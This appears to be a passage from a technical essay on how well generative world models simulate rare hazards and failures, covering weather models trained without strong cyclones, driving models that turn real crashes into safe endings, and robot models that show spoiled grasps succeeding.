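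The effect appeared in their experiment with Real-NVP, a generator that turns Gaussian noise into data in one pass. On a measure of tail heaviness, the target data scored 0.81, while the noise and the trained generator's output both scored 0.15. The theorem covers many networks because linear layers combined with the standard activation functions are Lipschitz, as *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching* (2026) notes.

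The theorem doesn't explain why a generator leaves out a child, however. Pixel values are bounded, so video can't have a heavy tail in this sense, and a generator could produce a child from one ten-thousandth of its noise without contradicting the theorem. The theorem matters for models that output speeds, forces or weather, though even for these, L may be large enough for the generator to fit well over the range a tester cares about.

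One response is to replace the Gaussian noise with noise from a Student-t distribution, as Pandey, Pathak and colleagues (2024) did in *Heavy-Tailed Diffusion Models*. They divided each Gaussian draw by √κ, where κ is a random positive number. Occasionally κ is close to zero, which makes the noise very large, and a single parameter, ν, controls how often this happens. On high-resolution US weather data, their version captured extreme values much better than the standard diffusion model did.

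Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Ocello (2026), in *Do Heavy Tails Help Diffusion?*, doubt that heavy-tailed diffusion is a general solution. They split a diffusion model's error into one part from the starting noise and another from imperfect training. Their bound on the starting error shrinks as e^(−cT) for the heavy-tailed method they analysed and as T^(−1/2) for the Gaussian method, where T is the length of the noising process. But the heavy-tailed method's training errors add up over the whole length T. With limited data, these errors can cancel the advantage, and Gaussian models could do better in the paper's experiments.

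*Annealed Lévy Diffusion via Gaussian Surrogate Reverse Dynamics* (2026) combines the approaches, using heavy-tailed noise to reach the extremes and Gaussian noise to refine the result. It traces part of the problem, which it calls "tail blindness", to the scarcity of extreme examples in the training data, and changing the noise distribution doesn't add more of them.

### Removing the strongest cyclones

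Weather provides the cleanest test of how much a model can work out about extremes it has never seen. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) used FourCastNet, a learned model that predicts the atmosphere six hours ahead and then uses each prediction as the input for the next, as a world model does in a rollout. From the weather record for 1979–2015, they removed every sample in which air pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hPa. This took out roughly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones and a quarter of the data. As a control, they made a second dataset by removing the same amount of data at random but keeping the strong cyclones. A third dataset lacked strong cyclones only in the Western Pacific, and a fourth only in the North Atlantic. They trained five models on each of these four datasets and five on the full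 record, then tested all 25 on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018–2023.

For Hurricane Lee in 2023, nearly all the forecasts from the full and control models took the pressure below 970 hPa, the threshold for Category 5. Every forecast from the models trained without strong cyclones had Lee weakening at first, and the pressure stayed above 980 hPa for the full five days. For the other storms too, when the researchers started these models in the middle of an already intense storm, the models predicted that it would weaken towards strengths they had seen in training. Yet they tracked the storms' paths about as well as the full models and had similar scores for global weather, so the usual scores alone would not have revealed the failure.

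Training on strong storms from other oceans did help. Models trained on those storms but no strong Pacific cyclones still forecast that Pacific storms would intensify, and for 3 of 13 they did about as well as models trained on everything. Storms outside the tropics, some with equally low pressure, were in all the training sets but didn't help, apparently because different physics drives them. If driving models learn in the same way, recordings of children emerging from behind buses in another city should be useful for the van, but many hours of children walking along pavements may not be.

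The follow-up study of the Dubai storm supports this account. The highest 12-hour rainfall for Dubai in the training data was 33 mm, but the learned model GraphCast predicted over 50 mm five days ahead. To find out how, Sun and colleagues trained GraphCast further on data in which they had capped the rainfall of similar storms elsewhere at 30 mm, leaving Dubai's own records unchanged. The new forecast for Dubai fell to slightly above 30 mm, though the winds and pressures were still right. GraphCast had evidently learned about heavy rain from storms in other places, not by extrapolating from Dubai's weaker ones. But it underpredicted five storms that were extreme by worldwide standards, forecasting 30 to 60 mm when 90 to 100 mm fell, even though its training data included rainfall of up to 126 mm.

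The 2025 experiment used an older model that gives one forecast at a time, so newer models that generate a spread of forecasts might do better. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested three of them on 178 cyclones. The best, FGN, forecast location better than the leading physics-based system for about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare from 2025. But FGN and GenCast, another of the three, still tended to underestimate peak winds, while the physics-based system stayed within 10% of the reference.

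Targeted data seems to narrow that gap. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, which had a cyclone database added to its training data and predicts intensity better than specialised regional models. Neither result contradicts the removal experiment, because these models were trained on data that included strong cyclones.

Developers hope to estimate tail risk by running learned climate models for thousands of simulated years and counting the extremes. Sun and colleagues warn that such runs may contain no reliable information about events stronger and rarer than those in the training record. The same would apply to a billion simulated miles from a driving model whose training data lacks the relevant kind of crash.

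### Hazards that are artefacts

World models can also give hazards too much probability, because errors that build up over a rollout can produce hazards that aren't real. Zeng and Dong list drift and hallucination over long rollouts among the common failures of driving models. In the cyclone experiment, a few forecasts from the models trained without strong cyclones reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down. A program that checked only the pressure would have recorded these forecasts as Category 5 storms.

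Suppose a driving model produces a phantom pedestrian in one of every 10,000 chunks of video. If a rollout has fifteen chunks, about 0.15% of rollouts will contain a phantom, which is 15 times the true rate for the child. Longer rollouts contain more phantoms. Training on accidents can also add false hazards. The model in *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* generated a collision for 8% of the collision-free clips from its dashcam dataset, though for no more than 1% of those from nuScenes.

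Artefacts don't make up for missing hazards, even when the combined rate is right. Suppose one in a million of a model's rollouts shows a realistic child stepping out, and 99 in a million show a pedestrian materialising in the road. The combined rate is 1 in 10,000, which matches the true rate for the child, but 99% of those events are artefacts. They give the policy none of the warning a real child would, such as feet visible under the van, so a policy that brakes well for them may have learned nothing useful about children.

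### Can general video fill the gap?

Developers may be able to address much of this by using video from outside their fleets, since other people may have often filmed hazards that a fleet's recordings lack. Waymo built its world model by adapting Genie 3 to driving. Genie 3 is a general-purpose model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo contrasts this approach with training only on driving data, and says it can now explore situations its fleet never observed, such as a tornado, an elephant, or a truck facing the wrong way and blocking the road.

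The weather results make this plausible, since models did transfer extremes from one region to another. Waymo's examples show that the model can generate a tornado when an engineer asks for one, but not how often it would do so unprompted. General video doesn't show how often hazards really occur either, because people film and share crashes far more readily than uneventful drives.

Adapting the model to driving may also undo some of the benefit. GraphCast had learned about heavy rain from all over the world, but further training on data with capped rainfall removed most of the effect of that learning from its Dubai forecast. Training on fleet recordings, in which nearly every conflict ends safely, might similarly erase what a video model had learned about crashes. The accident-trained driving model also started from a pretrained general video model, Stable Video Diffusion, and its developers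 still added thousands of crash clips.

An experiment could largely settle whether pretraining teaches a model how often a rare event happens. A developer could pick an event that the fleet has met often enough to count, such as a dog running into the road once in 1,000 passes of a certain kind, and delete every example from the driving data but not from the general video used in pretraining. The developer would then adapt the pretrained model to the remaining driving data and generate 100,000 rollouts from matching scenes, without mentioning dogs in the prompt. If about 100 rollouts showed a dog running into the road, pretraining would have taught the model roughly the right frequency. If almost none did, but the model produced a convincing dog when prompted, pretraining would have taught it only what the event looks like.

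The developer has to check the outcomes separately, for example by starting rollouts at the moment a real dog entered the road, giving the model the car's actual path, and comparing the generated endings with the recorded ones, including cases where the car hit the dog. Good results would apply only to dogs, at a frequency of 1 in 1,000. To extend them to a child at 1 in 10,000, the developer would have to repeat the test on several progressively rarer events and see whether the model's error grows.

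## Driving models that turn collisions into safe endings

Researchers have already compared generated endings with recorded ones for car crashes, the same kind of check suggested for the dog. In *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models*, a team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison started two existing driving models from moments just before real collisions, and most of the generated videos ended safely. A model the team then trained on accident footage generated the collision far more often.

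### Starting just before a real crash

The test uses 100 dashcam videos from MM-AU, a public collection of accident footage. In each video, the car carrying the camera is in the crash. The researchers began rollouts about 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 seconds before impact, giving the model a single camera frame and the path the camera car actually took. They didn't tell it how anyone else would move, so the model determined whether the other car or pedestrian ended up in the way.

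Each model made one 25-frame video from each starting point. People then labelled every video as a collision or no collision, in random order and with the models' names hidden. A model's collision recall is the share of these real collisions for which it generates a collision.

The existing models are Vista (2024) and GEM (2025), and the researchers call their own the neutral world model. They also ran all three on uneventful clips to see how often each generated a collision that had not actually happened.

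| Model | Collisions generated, 0.5 s before a real one | 95% interval | False collisions on uneventful MM-AU clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vista | 9 of 100 | 5–16% | 1 of 50 |
| GEM | 12 of 100 | 7–20% | 1 of 50 |
| Neutral world model | 86 of 100 | 78–91% | 4 of 50 |

A hundred scenes is a small sample, but chance can't plausibly explain a gap between 12% and 86%. The difference in false collisions, 8% against 2%, is much weaker evidence because it represents only four clips against one.

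Even a perfect model would score below 100% from some starting points. The researchers chose these clips because they ended in crashes, but some of those crashes were still avoidable two seconds before impact. If one in four situations like a given clip ends in a collision, a model with the right probabilities will generate a collision in about a quarter of its rollouts. Half a second before impact, the outcome is much less uncertain. A car at 50 km/h covers about seven metres in that time and needs about 12 to stop, even with hard braking. Uncertainty about the outcome therefore can't explain a recall of 9%.

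### How the models avoid the crash

The researchers sorted the collision-free videos from the half-second test into four groups. In the largest group, the camera car leaves its prescribed path, for example by slowing or stopping before it reaches the other vehicle. In the second largest, the gap between the two vehicles stops closing because the other vehicle moves in step with the camera car or the whole scene freezes or degrades. These two groups account for nearly two-thirds of the 100 scenes for both Vista and GEM. In most of the rest, another road user changes speed or direction in time to avoid a collision, or fades out of the picture.

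In one clip, a van crosses the road and the camera car hits it. The van vanishes in Vista's rollout, and the camera car stops in GEM's. In another clip, the camera car runs into the car ahead. That car keeps its distance in Vista's rollout and accelerates away in GEM's.

Of the four, only a change by the other road user could have happened with the camera car on its recorded path. The most common failure is also the most misleading in a policy test. If a policy drives at a child without braking and the video shows the car stopping, a tester will credit the policy with braking it never did. A program could catch this by comparing the car's motion in the video with the policy's commands. But discarding the mismatched rollouts would mainly remove scenes that were heading for a crash, so the failure rate would still be too low. It would be better to report those rollouts separately as unresolved.

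### Adding real accidents to the training data

The researchers trained the new model on 11,500 samples of routine driving from nuScenes and 12,011 samples from MM-AU's accident videos. Most driving is straight, so they repeated clips of turns five times, and these counts include the repeats. Some MM-AU samples come from the part of a video before anything goes wrong. Counting the repeats, 41% of all samples show a crash.

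Training had two stages. First the researchers adapted a general video model to driving with an ordinary loss. They then froze it and trained an add-on network that takes in the car's path and, optionally, boxes marking where other road users will be. This second stage used the weighted loss from the last section, which in full is

loss = λ(s) · Σ (1 + q·A) · (ẑ − z)²

Here z is the recorded clip in compressed form, ẑ is the model's reconstruction of it from a noisy version, and λ(s) adjusts for the noise level s. To get A, the researchers compress a picture of the boxes and a blank picture in the same way, square the difference between the two compressed pictures, and rescale the result. The sum runs over every element of the compressed clip.

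The weighting probably contributed little to the 86%. The researchers often hid the boxes during training so that the model would also learn to work without them. For those frames, q is 0 and the loss is the ordinary one. The crash test also gave the models no future boxes. The study tested the effect of the weighting only on prescribed paths from STRIVE, a program that searches for dangerous traffic situations.

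That leaves the accident footage as the likely cause, and separate evidence supports this. In *StressDream*, Seo, Veer and colleagues (2026) tried to make Vista generate collisions by optimising its starting noise, but the original model couldn't produce them. A copy they had trained further, on data that included real collision videos, scored higher with random sampling than the original did with optimised noise, on an automatic measure of how well the video matched the requested event. This comparison is cleaner than the one between Vista and the neutral world model, which also differ in training method and sampling settings.

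### How much of the 86% is prediction?

Each model receives a path of four positions, at frames 5, 10, 15 and 20. The clips seem to run at six frames per second, since the researchers give a twelfth of a second as the largest error from rounding a start time to the nearest frame. If so, the first position comes about 0.8 seconds after the start, and all four positions in the half-second test show where the car went after the impact.

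This could reveal that a crash is coming, because a car that stops dead or gets knocked sideways leaves a path that uneventful drives rarely contain. The neutral world model trained on thousands of crash clips with paths like that, so it may have learned to generate a collision when given such a path. Vista and GEM received the same positions, but a model trained on hardly any crashes is most likely to treat a sudden stop as hard braking. That may partly explain why the camera car so often stopped early in their videos.

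A tester evaluating a policy doesn't have this information, because a planned path doesn't include the effects of a crash that hasn't happened yet. A fairer test would continue the car's motion from before the impact as if nothing were in the way, and give the models that path.

The sampling settings may matter too. The neutral world model uses guidance, which here combines its prediction with that of the original general video model. The guidance weight w rises steadily from 1 at the first frame to 9 at the last, reaching about 2 after half a second. If the trained model gives a collision a probability of 60% and the general model gives it 40%, then by the approximate formula in the last section, w = 2 would make the collision appear in about 77% of videos. Vista and GEM also ran with guidance, so none of the three recall figures is simply the probability that the model has learned.

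With only one video per starting point, the 9% recall also doesn't show whether more sampling would produce the missed collisions. If Vista had a 9% chance of generating the collision in every scene, 16 rollouts per scene would produce at least one collision in 78% of the scenes. If it always generated the collision in nine scenes out of 100 and never in the other 91, more rollouts would not raise the 9%. Optimised noise failed in *StressDream*, which suggests that Vista is closer to the second case, but generating more videos per scene would be an easy way to check.

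### Choosing the safer of two plans

Two further experiments avoid the problem with the path, because the models don't receive a path recorded in a crash. In both, the world model generates a video for each of two possible paths, and a program scores the videos and picks the path with the higher score:

R = S · (5·TTC + 5·P + 2·C) / 12

TTC increases with the time the car stays more than a metre away from other road users, P measures suitable progress, and C measures comfort. S is 1 unless the car comes within half a metre of someone. If that happens after t seconds, S is t/8, so a near-collision after 0.8 seconds cuts the whole score to a tenth.

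The first experiment used NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded driving. The researchers picked 200 scenes in which one of two driving policies produced a plan scoring above 0.9 out of 1 and the other produced a plan scoring below 0.2. Each policy had the better plan in half of the scenes. Choosing plans using Vista's videos gave an average score of 0.637, compared with 0.783 using the new model's videos. Always choosing the better plan would have given 0.959.

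Since the bad plans score between 0 and 0.2, choosing a plan at random would score between 0.48 and 0.58 on average. By the same arithmetic, the new model led to the better plan in roughly 80% of the scenes and Vista in roughly 60%. So the benefit is real, and it doesn't depend on any information from after a crash. It would be smaller in normal use, where two policies rarely differ this much.

For the second experiment, the researchers drove a van towards a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart while someone pulled the cart across the van's path. In three of the six trials, the dummy came out from behind a parked vehicle. From each trial they took five moments before the crossing, when the human driver kept going, and five during the response, when the driver braked. They treated the driver's choice as correct.

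| Stage | Vista | Neutral world model |
|---|---|---|
| Before the crossing | 30 of 30 correct | 27 of 30 correct |
| During the response | 9 of 30 correct | 30 of 30 correct |

In one example, Vista kept the dummy at a constant distance while the van drove on, the same failure as in the crash videos. The new model's three errors were all decisions to brake at the last moment before the crossing began.

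But five moments from one trial are far from independent. If we count trials instead, six successes out of six are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39% in such trials. The van also reached only about 7 to 14 km/h.

The experiment doesn't settle the case of a child hidden behind a parked van, although the setup looks similar. By the response stage the dummy has already started to cross, so the model only has to continue that movement. Before the crossing, driving on counts as correct even when the dummy is hidden behind the parked vehicle, so a system that slowed down as a precaution would have lost marks.

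### Crashes three million times too often

Human drivers have about four crashes per million miles, according to the figure quoted earlier. At 30 mph, a four-second clip covers a thirtieth of a mile, so roughly one clip in seven million contains a crash. In the new model's training samples, 41% of clips contain one, which is about three million times the human rate. "Neutral" therefore can't mean that the model generates crashes as often as they happen in real driving.

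This excess matters less for choosing between two plans, because it makes both look more dangerous, but it matters a great deal for estimating how often crashes happen. Suppose the new model is run on ordinary driving, where one clip in seven million is about to end in a crash, and its false-collision rate is 1%, the upper figure for nuScenes mentioned earlier. With a recall of 86%, it would generate about 80,000 false collisions for each correct one. For false and correct collisions to be equally common, the false-collision rate would have to be about one in eight million. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is that low would take about 24 million uneventful clips without a false collision.

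There is a standard correction for a changed mix, which is to multiply the model's odds of a collision by

(odds of a crash in real driving) / (odds of a crash in training)

Here the factor is about one in five million. The correction works in principle, but it requires impossible precision from the model. If a scene has a real 50% chance of a crash, a model trained on this mix should give odds of five million to one in favour of a crash. Nobody could distinguish those odds from one million to one by counting rollouts, yet the corrected probability would be 50% in the first case and about 17% in the second. The correction also assumes that the crash clips are typical of real crashes, which is doubtful for videos that people chose to put online.

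### Bad driving from a simulator

Developers can also get examples of crashes from a conventional simulator. *ReSim* (Yang, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) added 88,000 clips from CARLA, which renders driving scenes with ordinary computer graphics, to about four million clips of real driving. About half the CARLA clips are hazardous. In these, a competent program drives for one second, then a deliberately bad one drives for four. The bad program might turn sharply, force its way into another lane, or switch off the brakes and accelerate towards the car in front.

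The danger here always starts with the car itself. That is useful for studying what happens when a policy passes the van too fast, but it teaches the model little about when a child will step out.

ReSim's developers were careful about frequency in one respect. They always gave the model the car's path along with a CARLA clip, whereas they hid it for half the samples from NAVSIM. They wanted the model to learn what follows from a dangerous manoeuvre without learning that such manoeuvres are common. In other words, the simulated clips should improve

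p(future | scene, action)

and leave p(action | scene) as it is for human drivers. In a policy test this is a sensible division, because the policy supplies the actions. Real accident footage is harder to divide in this way. Many crashes start with somebody else's mistake, which is part of the future that the model has to generate, so adding crash videos also makes such mistakes more common.

In the first of three tests of the effect, 15 people each answered 40 questions comparing videos of dangerous paths from ReSim, a version of ReSim without the simulated clips, and Vista. ReSim got the most votes for both realism and following the path.

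Second, they estimated the car's path from the generated videos for 540 clips of normal driving and measured its distance from the intended path. The average error was 1.89 for Vista, 1.18 for ReSim without simulated clips and 0.86 with them. Real video had an error of 0.58, which comes from the measurement itself.

Third, they had ReSim choose between two policies in 300 NAVSIM scenes where one succeeded and the other failed. Scores are out of 100.

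| How the plan was chosen | Score |
|---|---|
| Always the same policy | 47–48 |
| Vista's videos | 59.2 |
| Average of the two plans | 66.8 |
| ReSim without simulated clips | 69.7 |
| ReSim | 74.1 |
| Always the better plan | 94.2 |

The simulated clips added 4.4 points, but ReSim was already more than 10 points ahead of Vista without them, so most of its advantage came from other changes, such as a different base model. Averaging the two plans, which needs no world model, also beat Vista by a wide margin. That average would have been a useful comparison for the neutral world model's 0.783. That result can't be compared directly with ReSim's 74.1 because it comes from different scenes and policies.

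ReSim follows dangerous paths better than Vista does, which should help with the most common failure in the crash videos, where the camera car leaves its path. It is unknown whether ReSim would also keep the other vehicle from vanishing. Yang and colleagues didn't measure ReSim's collision recall on real crashes.

### Would a current model do better?

Vista and GEM are old for this field, and their results may not carry over to newer models. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DriveOddsBench*, compared Vista with ten other models, several of them from 2026, on 200 scenes of ordinary driving. Each model generated 16 futures per scene, and a program measured quantities such as the distance to the car ahead. If a model's probabilities are right, the real future is like a seventeenth draw, so its value should be the highest or lowest of the 17 in 2/17 of cases, or 11.8%.

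For Vista, the real value fell outside the range of its 16 samples in 51% of cases. The rate was 28% for Orbis 2, the best model, and 30% for NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Nano, but the worst rate, 61%, also came from a 2026 model. All 11 models generated futures that were too similar to one another. In one scene, chosen to illustrate the problem, the car ahead braked in reality but in none of Orbis 2's 16 futures.

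These scenes contain no crashes, so they can't be used to measure recall. They suggest that the best current models would probably exceed Vista's 9% but still assign too little probability to unusual outcomes.

No public test seems to have started a production-scale model from 2026, such as Waymo's, just before real crashes without telling it what happened next. The closest is *A Physics-Grounded Benchmark for Multi-Agent Dynamics in World Models* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested Google's Veo 3.1 and two other commercial video models on 100 simulated crashes and 16 real ones. The scores measure whether the generated crash obeys physics. Each clip comes with a text description of the impact, so the test can't show whether a model would generate a crash unprompted.

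One of these scores penalises vehicles that gain energy in a collision, and a video with no contact gets the worst value, 1. Veo averaged 0.75, while the original crash videos, most of them simulated, averaged 0.25 on a larger set of clips. We can't work out from Veo's average alone how many of its videos lack contact. The share would be about two-thirds if its collisions were as realistic as those in the original videos, and lower if they were less realistic.

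*BADAS-3.0* (2026) describes a benchmark that replays 100 real dashcam collisions and near-misses to test whether a driving planner keeps clear of the hazard. The benchmark doesn't involve generated futures, but a developer could start a world model from the same clips, continue the car's path as if no crash were coming, and draw 16 or more rollouts from each. The near-misses would be especially useful because a model that has only learned to generate crashes from alarming images would turn many of them into collisions.

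## Robot models that predict success when actions fail

Researchers can test whether a world model predicts failures more easily with a robot arm than with a car crash, because the arm's failures are easier to repeat. For example, they take a recording in which the arm moves a cup, change the commands so that the gripper opens too early, and check whether the model shows the cup falling. Several teams ran tests of this kind in 2026, and many of the generated videos showed the task succeeding anyway.

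### Spoiling an action that works

In MiraBench, Yang and colleagues start from commands that complete a task and spoil them in one of six ways. The grip is too weak, the gripper lets go early, the object slips while the arm carries it, the contact wavers, the wrist tilts, or the hand overshoots the object. The starting image stays the same. They define a model's optimism bias as

OB = average of Y(generated video), over actions for which Y(real outcome) = 0

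where Y is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails. They report 1 − OB and call it failure preservation, so a perfect model scores 100%.

Of the 12 model configurations they tested, six take raw motor commands, which is what a policy under test produces.

| Model | Parameters | Tasks completed with good commands | Failure preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo | 2 billion | 14.0% | 48.7% |
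| DreamDojo, further trained | 2 billion | 92.0% | 23.1% |
| DreamDojo | 14 billion | 18.0% | 12.8% |
| DreamDojo, further trained | 14 billion | 92.0% | 12.8% |
| Cosmos-GR1 | 2 billion | 68.0% | 17.5% |
| Cosmos-GR1 | 14 billion | 54.0% | 15.4% |

DreamDojo first learned from a large collection of videos of people, then trained further on successful recordings of a humanoid robot, the GR-1. The further training made the smaller model much better at showing successful tasks but worse at showing failures, as we would expect if it had mainly learned what success looks like. Using a larger model didn't help with failures either. Nearly all the failure scores are multiples of 1/39, which suggests about 39 test cases per model. The fall from 48.7% to 23.1% would then mean 9 cases instead of 19, a difference that chance would produce only a few times in a hundred.

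The other six configurations take instructions in words, and the researchers described the failure to them in words too. These configurations scored between 30.8% and 87.2%. This test is probably easier, because a phrase about a weak grip indicates the failure more clearly than a slightly different number in a list of commands. The researchers tested the larger Cosmos-GR1 model both ways, and it scored 30.8% with words and 15.4% with commands.

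The larger DreamDojo completed only 18% of tasks with good commands, yet it was scored as optimistic for 87% of the spoiled ones. The two figures come from different tests, but a model that rarely finishes a task seems unlikely to show false success so often. The automatic judge probably checks whether the model's video for the spoiled commands still matches its video for the good ones. If so, a model whose video doesn't change would be scored as optimistic even if neither video shows a finished task. Failing to respond to changed commands is still a serious fault in a simulator, but it is slightly different from showing false success.

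The formula also assumes that every spoiled action fails, but a gripper may still hold the cup after a mild tilt of the wrist. When another team later applied the same six kinds of change at various strengths in a conventional simulator, 1,196 of 1,680 spoiled actions in one group of tasks still succeeded. MiraBench may use stronger changes, but if some of them are mild, some of its "optimistic" videos are correct.

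### The right number of failures in the wrong places

MiraBench gives each model a fixed list of commands, so no policy reacts to the generated video. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) ran the same policies in closed loop in seven world models and in a reference environment, either a conventional simulator or a real humanoid robot. Its main results come from RoboTwin, a simulator of two-armed robots, with five policies each run 50 times on each of 20 tasks. The study also repeated the simulator runs to see how much two sets of runs differ by chance.

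| Agreement with the reference | Simulator run again | Best world model | Worst world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of success rates across policies | 0.942 | 0.597 | −0.307 |
| Correlation of failure rates at each stage of a task | 0.903 | 0.095 | −0.123 |
| Average error in the rates of planning and execution failures | 6 points | 16 points | 34 points |

In a planning failure, the robot goes for the wrong object or does things in the wrong order. In an execution failure, it tries the right thing but carries it out badly. DW05, the model with the best correlation for success rates, scored only 0.052 for the stage at which policies fail, so a model can be fairly good for ranking policies but nearly useless for diagnosing their failures.

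When the task was to arrange blocks by size, a policy called FastWAM failed at an identifiable stage in 88% of simulator runs and 76% of DreamDojo runs. The stages at which it failed differed more. It failed to grasp the small block in 66% of runs in the simulator but only 6% in DreamDojo, where it failed at the placing stage in 46%. An engineer who trusted the videos would work on the wrong part of the policy. The stage also matters for safety, because a robot that can't pick up a glass leaves it on the table, while one that fails a few seconds later may drop it. On this task, four of the seven models produced more failures than the simulator, so the models don't always overestimate the overall success rate.

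Zhang and colleagues also looked for small changes that break a policy. In the simulator, they moved, turned or resized an object step by step until they found two neighbouring settings whose success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points. They kept 60 such pairs. In one pair, turning a bottle by 20 degrees cut a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four of the seven world models predicted that success would rise, and one predicted no change. The other two predicted a fall of only 20 points.

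Across all pairs and models, 400 of 420 predictions (95.2%) understated the size of the change. Repeated simulator runs reproduced the differences to within about two points on average, so the understatement can't be explained by the tendency of pairs picked for a large difference to show a smaller one when retested.

The 95.2% measures how often the models understated a change, not how often they were optimistic. A model that ignored the bottle's angle would understate every change, whether it predicted 90% success throughout or 10%. Either way, a tester looking for dangerous conditions would miss the one that matters. The models also often got the direction of the change wrong. They scored between 26% and 76% on direction, depending on the model and on what the researchers changed, with "no change" counted as wrong.

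### Retraining on failures that really happened

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, tried to repair existing models, and they give a simple argument for why the models need it. Suppose the training data show only one action for each situation x, namely a = π(x). Take any predictor of success f(x, a). Then

h(x) = f(x, π(x))

fits the data exactly as well, although h doesn't use the action at all. Nothing in the data penalises a model for ignoring the action. A trained network need not end up like h, but to rule h out, the data must show the same situation with different actions and different results.

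Their method, CureWM, produces such data. It takes a successful demonstration and, from a chosen moment onward, alters the commands using one of MiraBench's changes at several strengths. The researchers then execute every altered sequence, in a simulator or on a real arm, and record whether it failed. They add all of these sequences to the training data, whether or not they failed, and continue training the model with its original loss.

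Most of the evidence comes from Cosmos Policy, a model that controls a robot and also predicts a value, which should be high when the task is going to succeed. The researchers count a value above 0.5 as a prediction of success. They also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen successful action gets a higher value than a randomly chosen failing one; random guessing would give 0.5. The tasks come from LIBERO, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks, and the altered sequences in the training data come only from its LIBERO-Goal group.

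| Tasks | Training | Failing actions scored as successes | Successful actions scored as failures | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | Official data only | 79.6% | 31.0% | 0.495 |
| LIBERO-Goal | CureWM | 30.2% | 38.0% | 0.743 |
| LIBERO-Spatial | Official data only | 64.0% | 36.3% | 0.522 |
| LIBERO-Spatial | CureWM | 47.7% | 35.0% | 0.629 |
| LIBERO-10 | Official data only | 2.5% | 99.1% | 0.483 |
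| LIBERO-10 | CureWM | 2.5% | 99.4% | 0.493 |

On LIBERO-Goal, the model without the new data predicted success for 80% of the failing actions and only 69% of the successful ones, so it was worse than chance at telling them apart. After CureWM, these figures fell to 30% and 62%. This is an improvement, though false alarms, meaning successful actions predicted to fail, rose from 31% to 38%.

The 30% is also the best of four training runs. The others went as high as 43%, and the average was 38%. Only 53 of the 484 test failures came from demonstrations absent from the official training data, so the model had usually been trained on the successful version of the action it was evaluating. The improvement carried over partly to LIBERO-Spatial and hardly at all to LIBERO-10.

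### When low optimism is only pessimism

On LIBERO-10, the model gives almost every action a low value. It scores 99% of successful actions as failures, and its AUROC is no better than chance. Because it scores only 2.5% of failing actions as successes, LIBERO-10 would be its best result if optimism were the only measure. A model that always predicted failure would have an optimism bias of zero, but it would not help a tester tell failing actions from successful ones.

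General pessimism can make ordinary failure data look more useful than they are. Xu and colleagues compared two training sets, one with 140 failures that policies produced on their own and the other with 140 of the deliberately altered actions. The rest of the training was the same. The policies' own failures cut optimism from 79.3% to 66.9%, but the average value fell by 0.05 for failing actions and by 0.04 for successful ones, so most of the change was general pessimism. The altered actions cut optimism to 46.9% and lowered the average value by 0.13 for failing actions but only 0.01 for successful ones.

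This comparison somewhat favours training on altered actions, because the test uses the same kind of failure. When the researchers left one type of change out of training, the model improved unevenly on that type. We don't know which training set would do better on the failures testers most want to find, which are those a new policy produces on its own.

Even the improved model can't be used to read off a failure rate, because false alarms swamp rare failures here just as they do when people review rollouts. With d again the share of failures caught, f the share of successes flagged by mistake and p the policy's real failure rate, the model will report a rate of

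r = p·d + (1 − p)·f

For CureWM on LIBERO-Goal, d is 0.70 and f is 0.38. A policy that fails once in 100 attempts would appear to fail 38.3% of the time, and one that fails once in 10,000 attempts would appear to fail 38.0% of the time. In principle a tester can solve the equation for p:

p = (r − f) / (d − f)

But an error of one percentage point in f shifts p by about three points. The estimate of f comes from 1,196 successful actions. Even if they were all independent, its standard error would be about 1.4 points, which means a standard error of more than four points in p. That is far too imprecise to measure rare failures. For the unrepaired model, d is smaller than f, so the correction would move p in the wrong direction. The true f may be lower in ordinary use, since these successes all came from spoiled actions that happened to work, but it would have to be thousands of times lower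 for the correction to be useful there.

The team also tested its method with a different video-generating model, on a real arm that picked up a cup and put it down. Each of two rounds used 15 failing sequences. A program classified each prediction by whether its final image was closer to the recorded success or the recorded failure. It counted 27 of 30 predictions as successes after further training on successful demonstrations alone, and 10 of 30 after CureWM.

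In the 15 sequences of the first round, human raters saw a success in 8 of the model's videos before repair and in none afterwards, while the program counted 13 before and 6 after. The automatic measure therefore exaggerated the problem, but the raters confirmed the improvement. Training on the cup did not clearly help with picking up a cube.

### Failures that look plausible

Executing every altered action is slow, so *DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) skips that step. It alters where a recorded arm movement ends, has its model generate a video of the result, and scores the video with a program trained on human labels of visual defects. A typical defect is an object that rises with the gripper even though the gripper missed it. Reinforcement learning then steers the model towards videos with fewer defects. In 160 test cases, human judges found faulty interactions in 48% of the videos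 before this training and 6% after it. The trained model therefore did about as well as GE-Sim 2.0, an existing model with a rate of 7.5%.

This removes the crudest false successes but can't settle the borderline cases. If a grip is barely strong enough, a cup that stays in the gripper and one that slips out can both look natural, and the scoring program has no recording of what would really have happened.

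Other measures of appearance can be misleading. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaWorld-1*, had people judge whether generated robot runs ended the same way as real ones. A standard score for background stability correlated at −0.45 with those judgements, partly because a video in which nothing moves scores well. In four tasks with real robots, several models from a public competition overestimated how often policies succeed. GigaWorld-1, whose training data include failed runs, came closer to the real rates.

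### A video model that ranks policies well

Other results are much more favourable to world models. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google DeepMind researchers adapted the video model Veo 2 to a two-armed robot. They ran eight versions of a policy in the adapted model, on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and people scored each eight-second video as a success or a failure. The model ranked the eight versions accurately. Its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones, whereas optimism bias would have made them higher.

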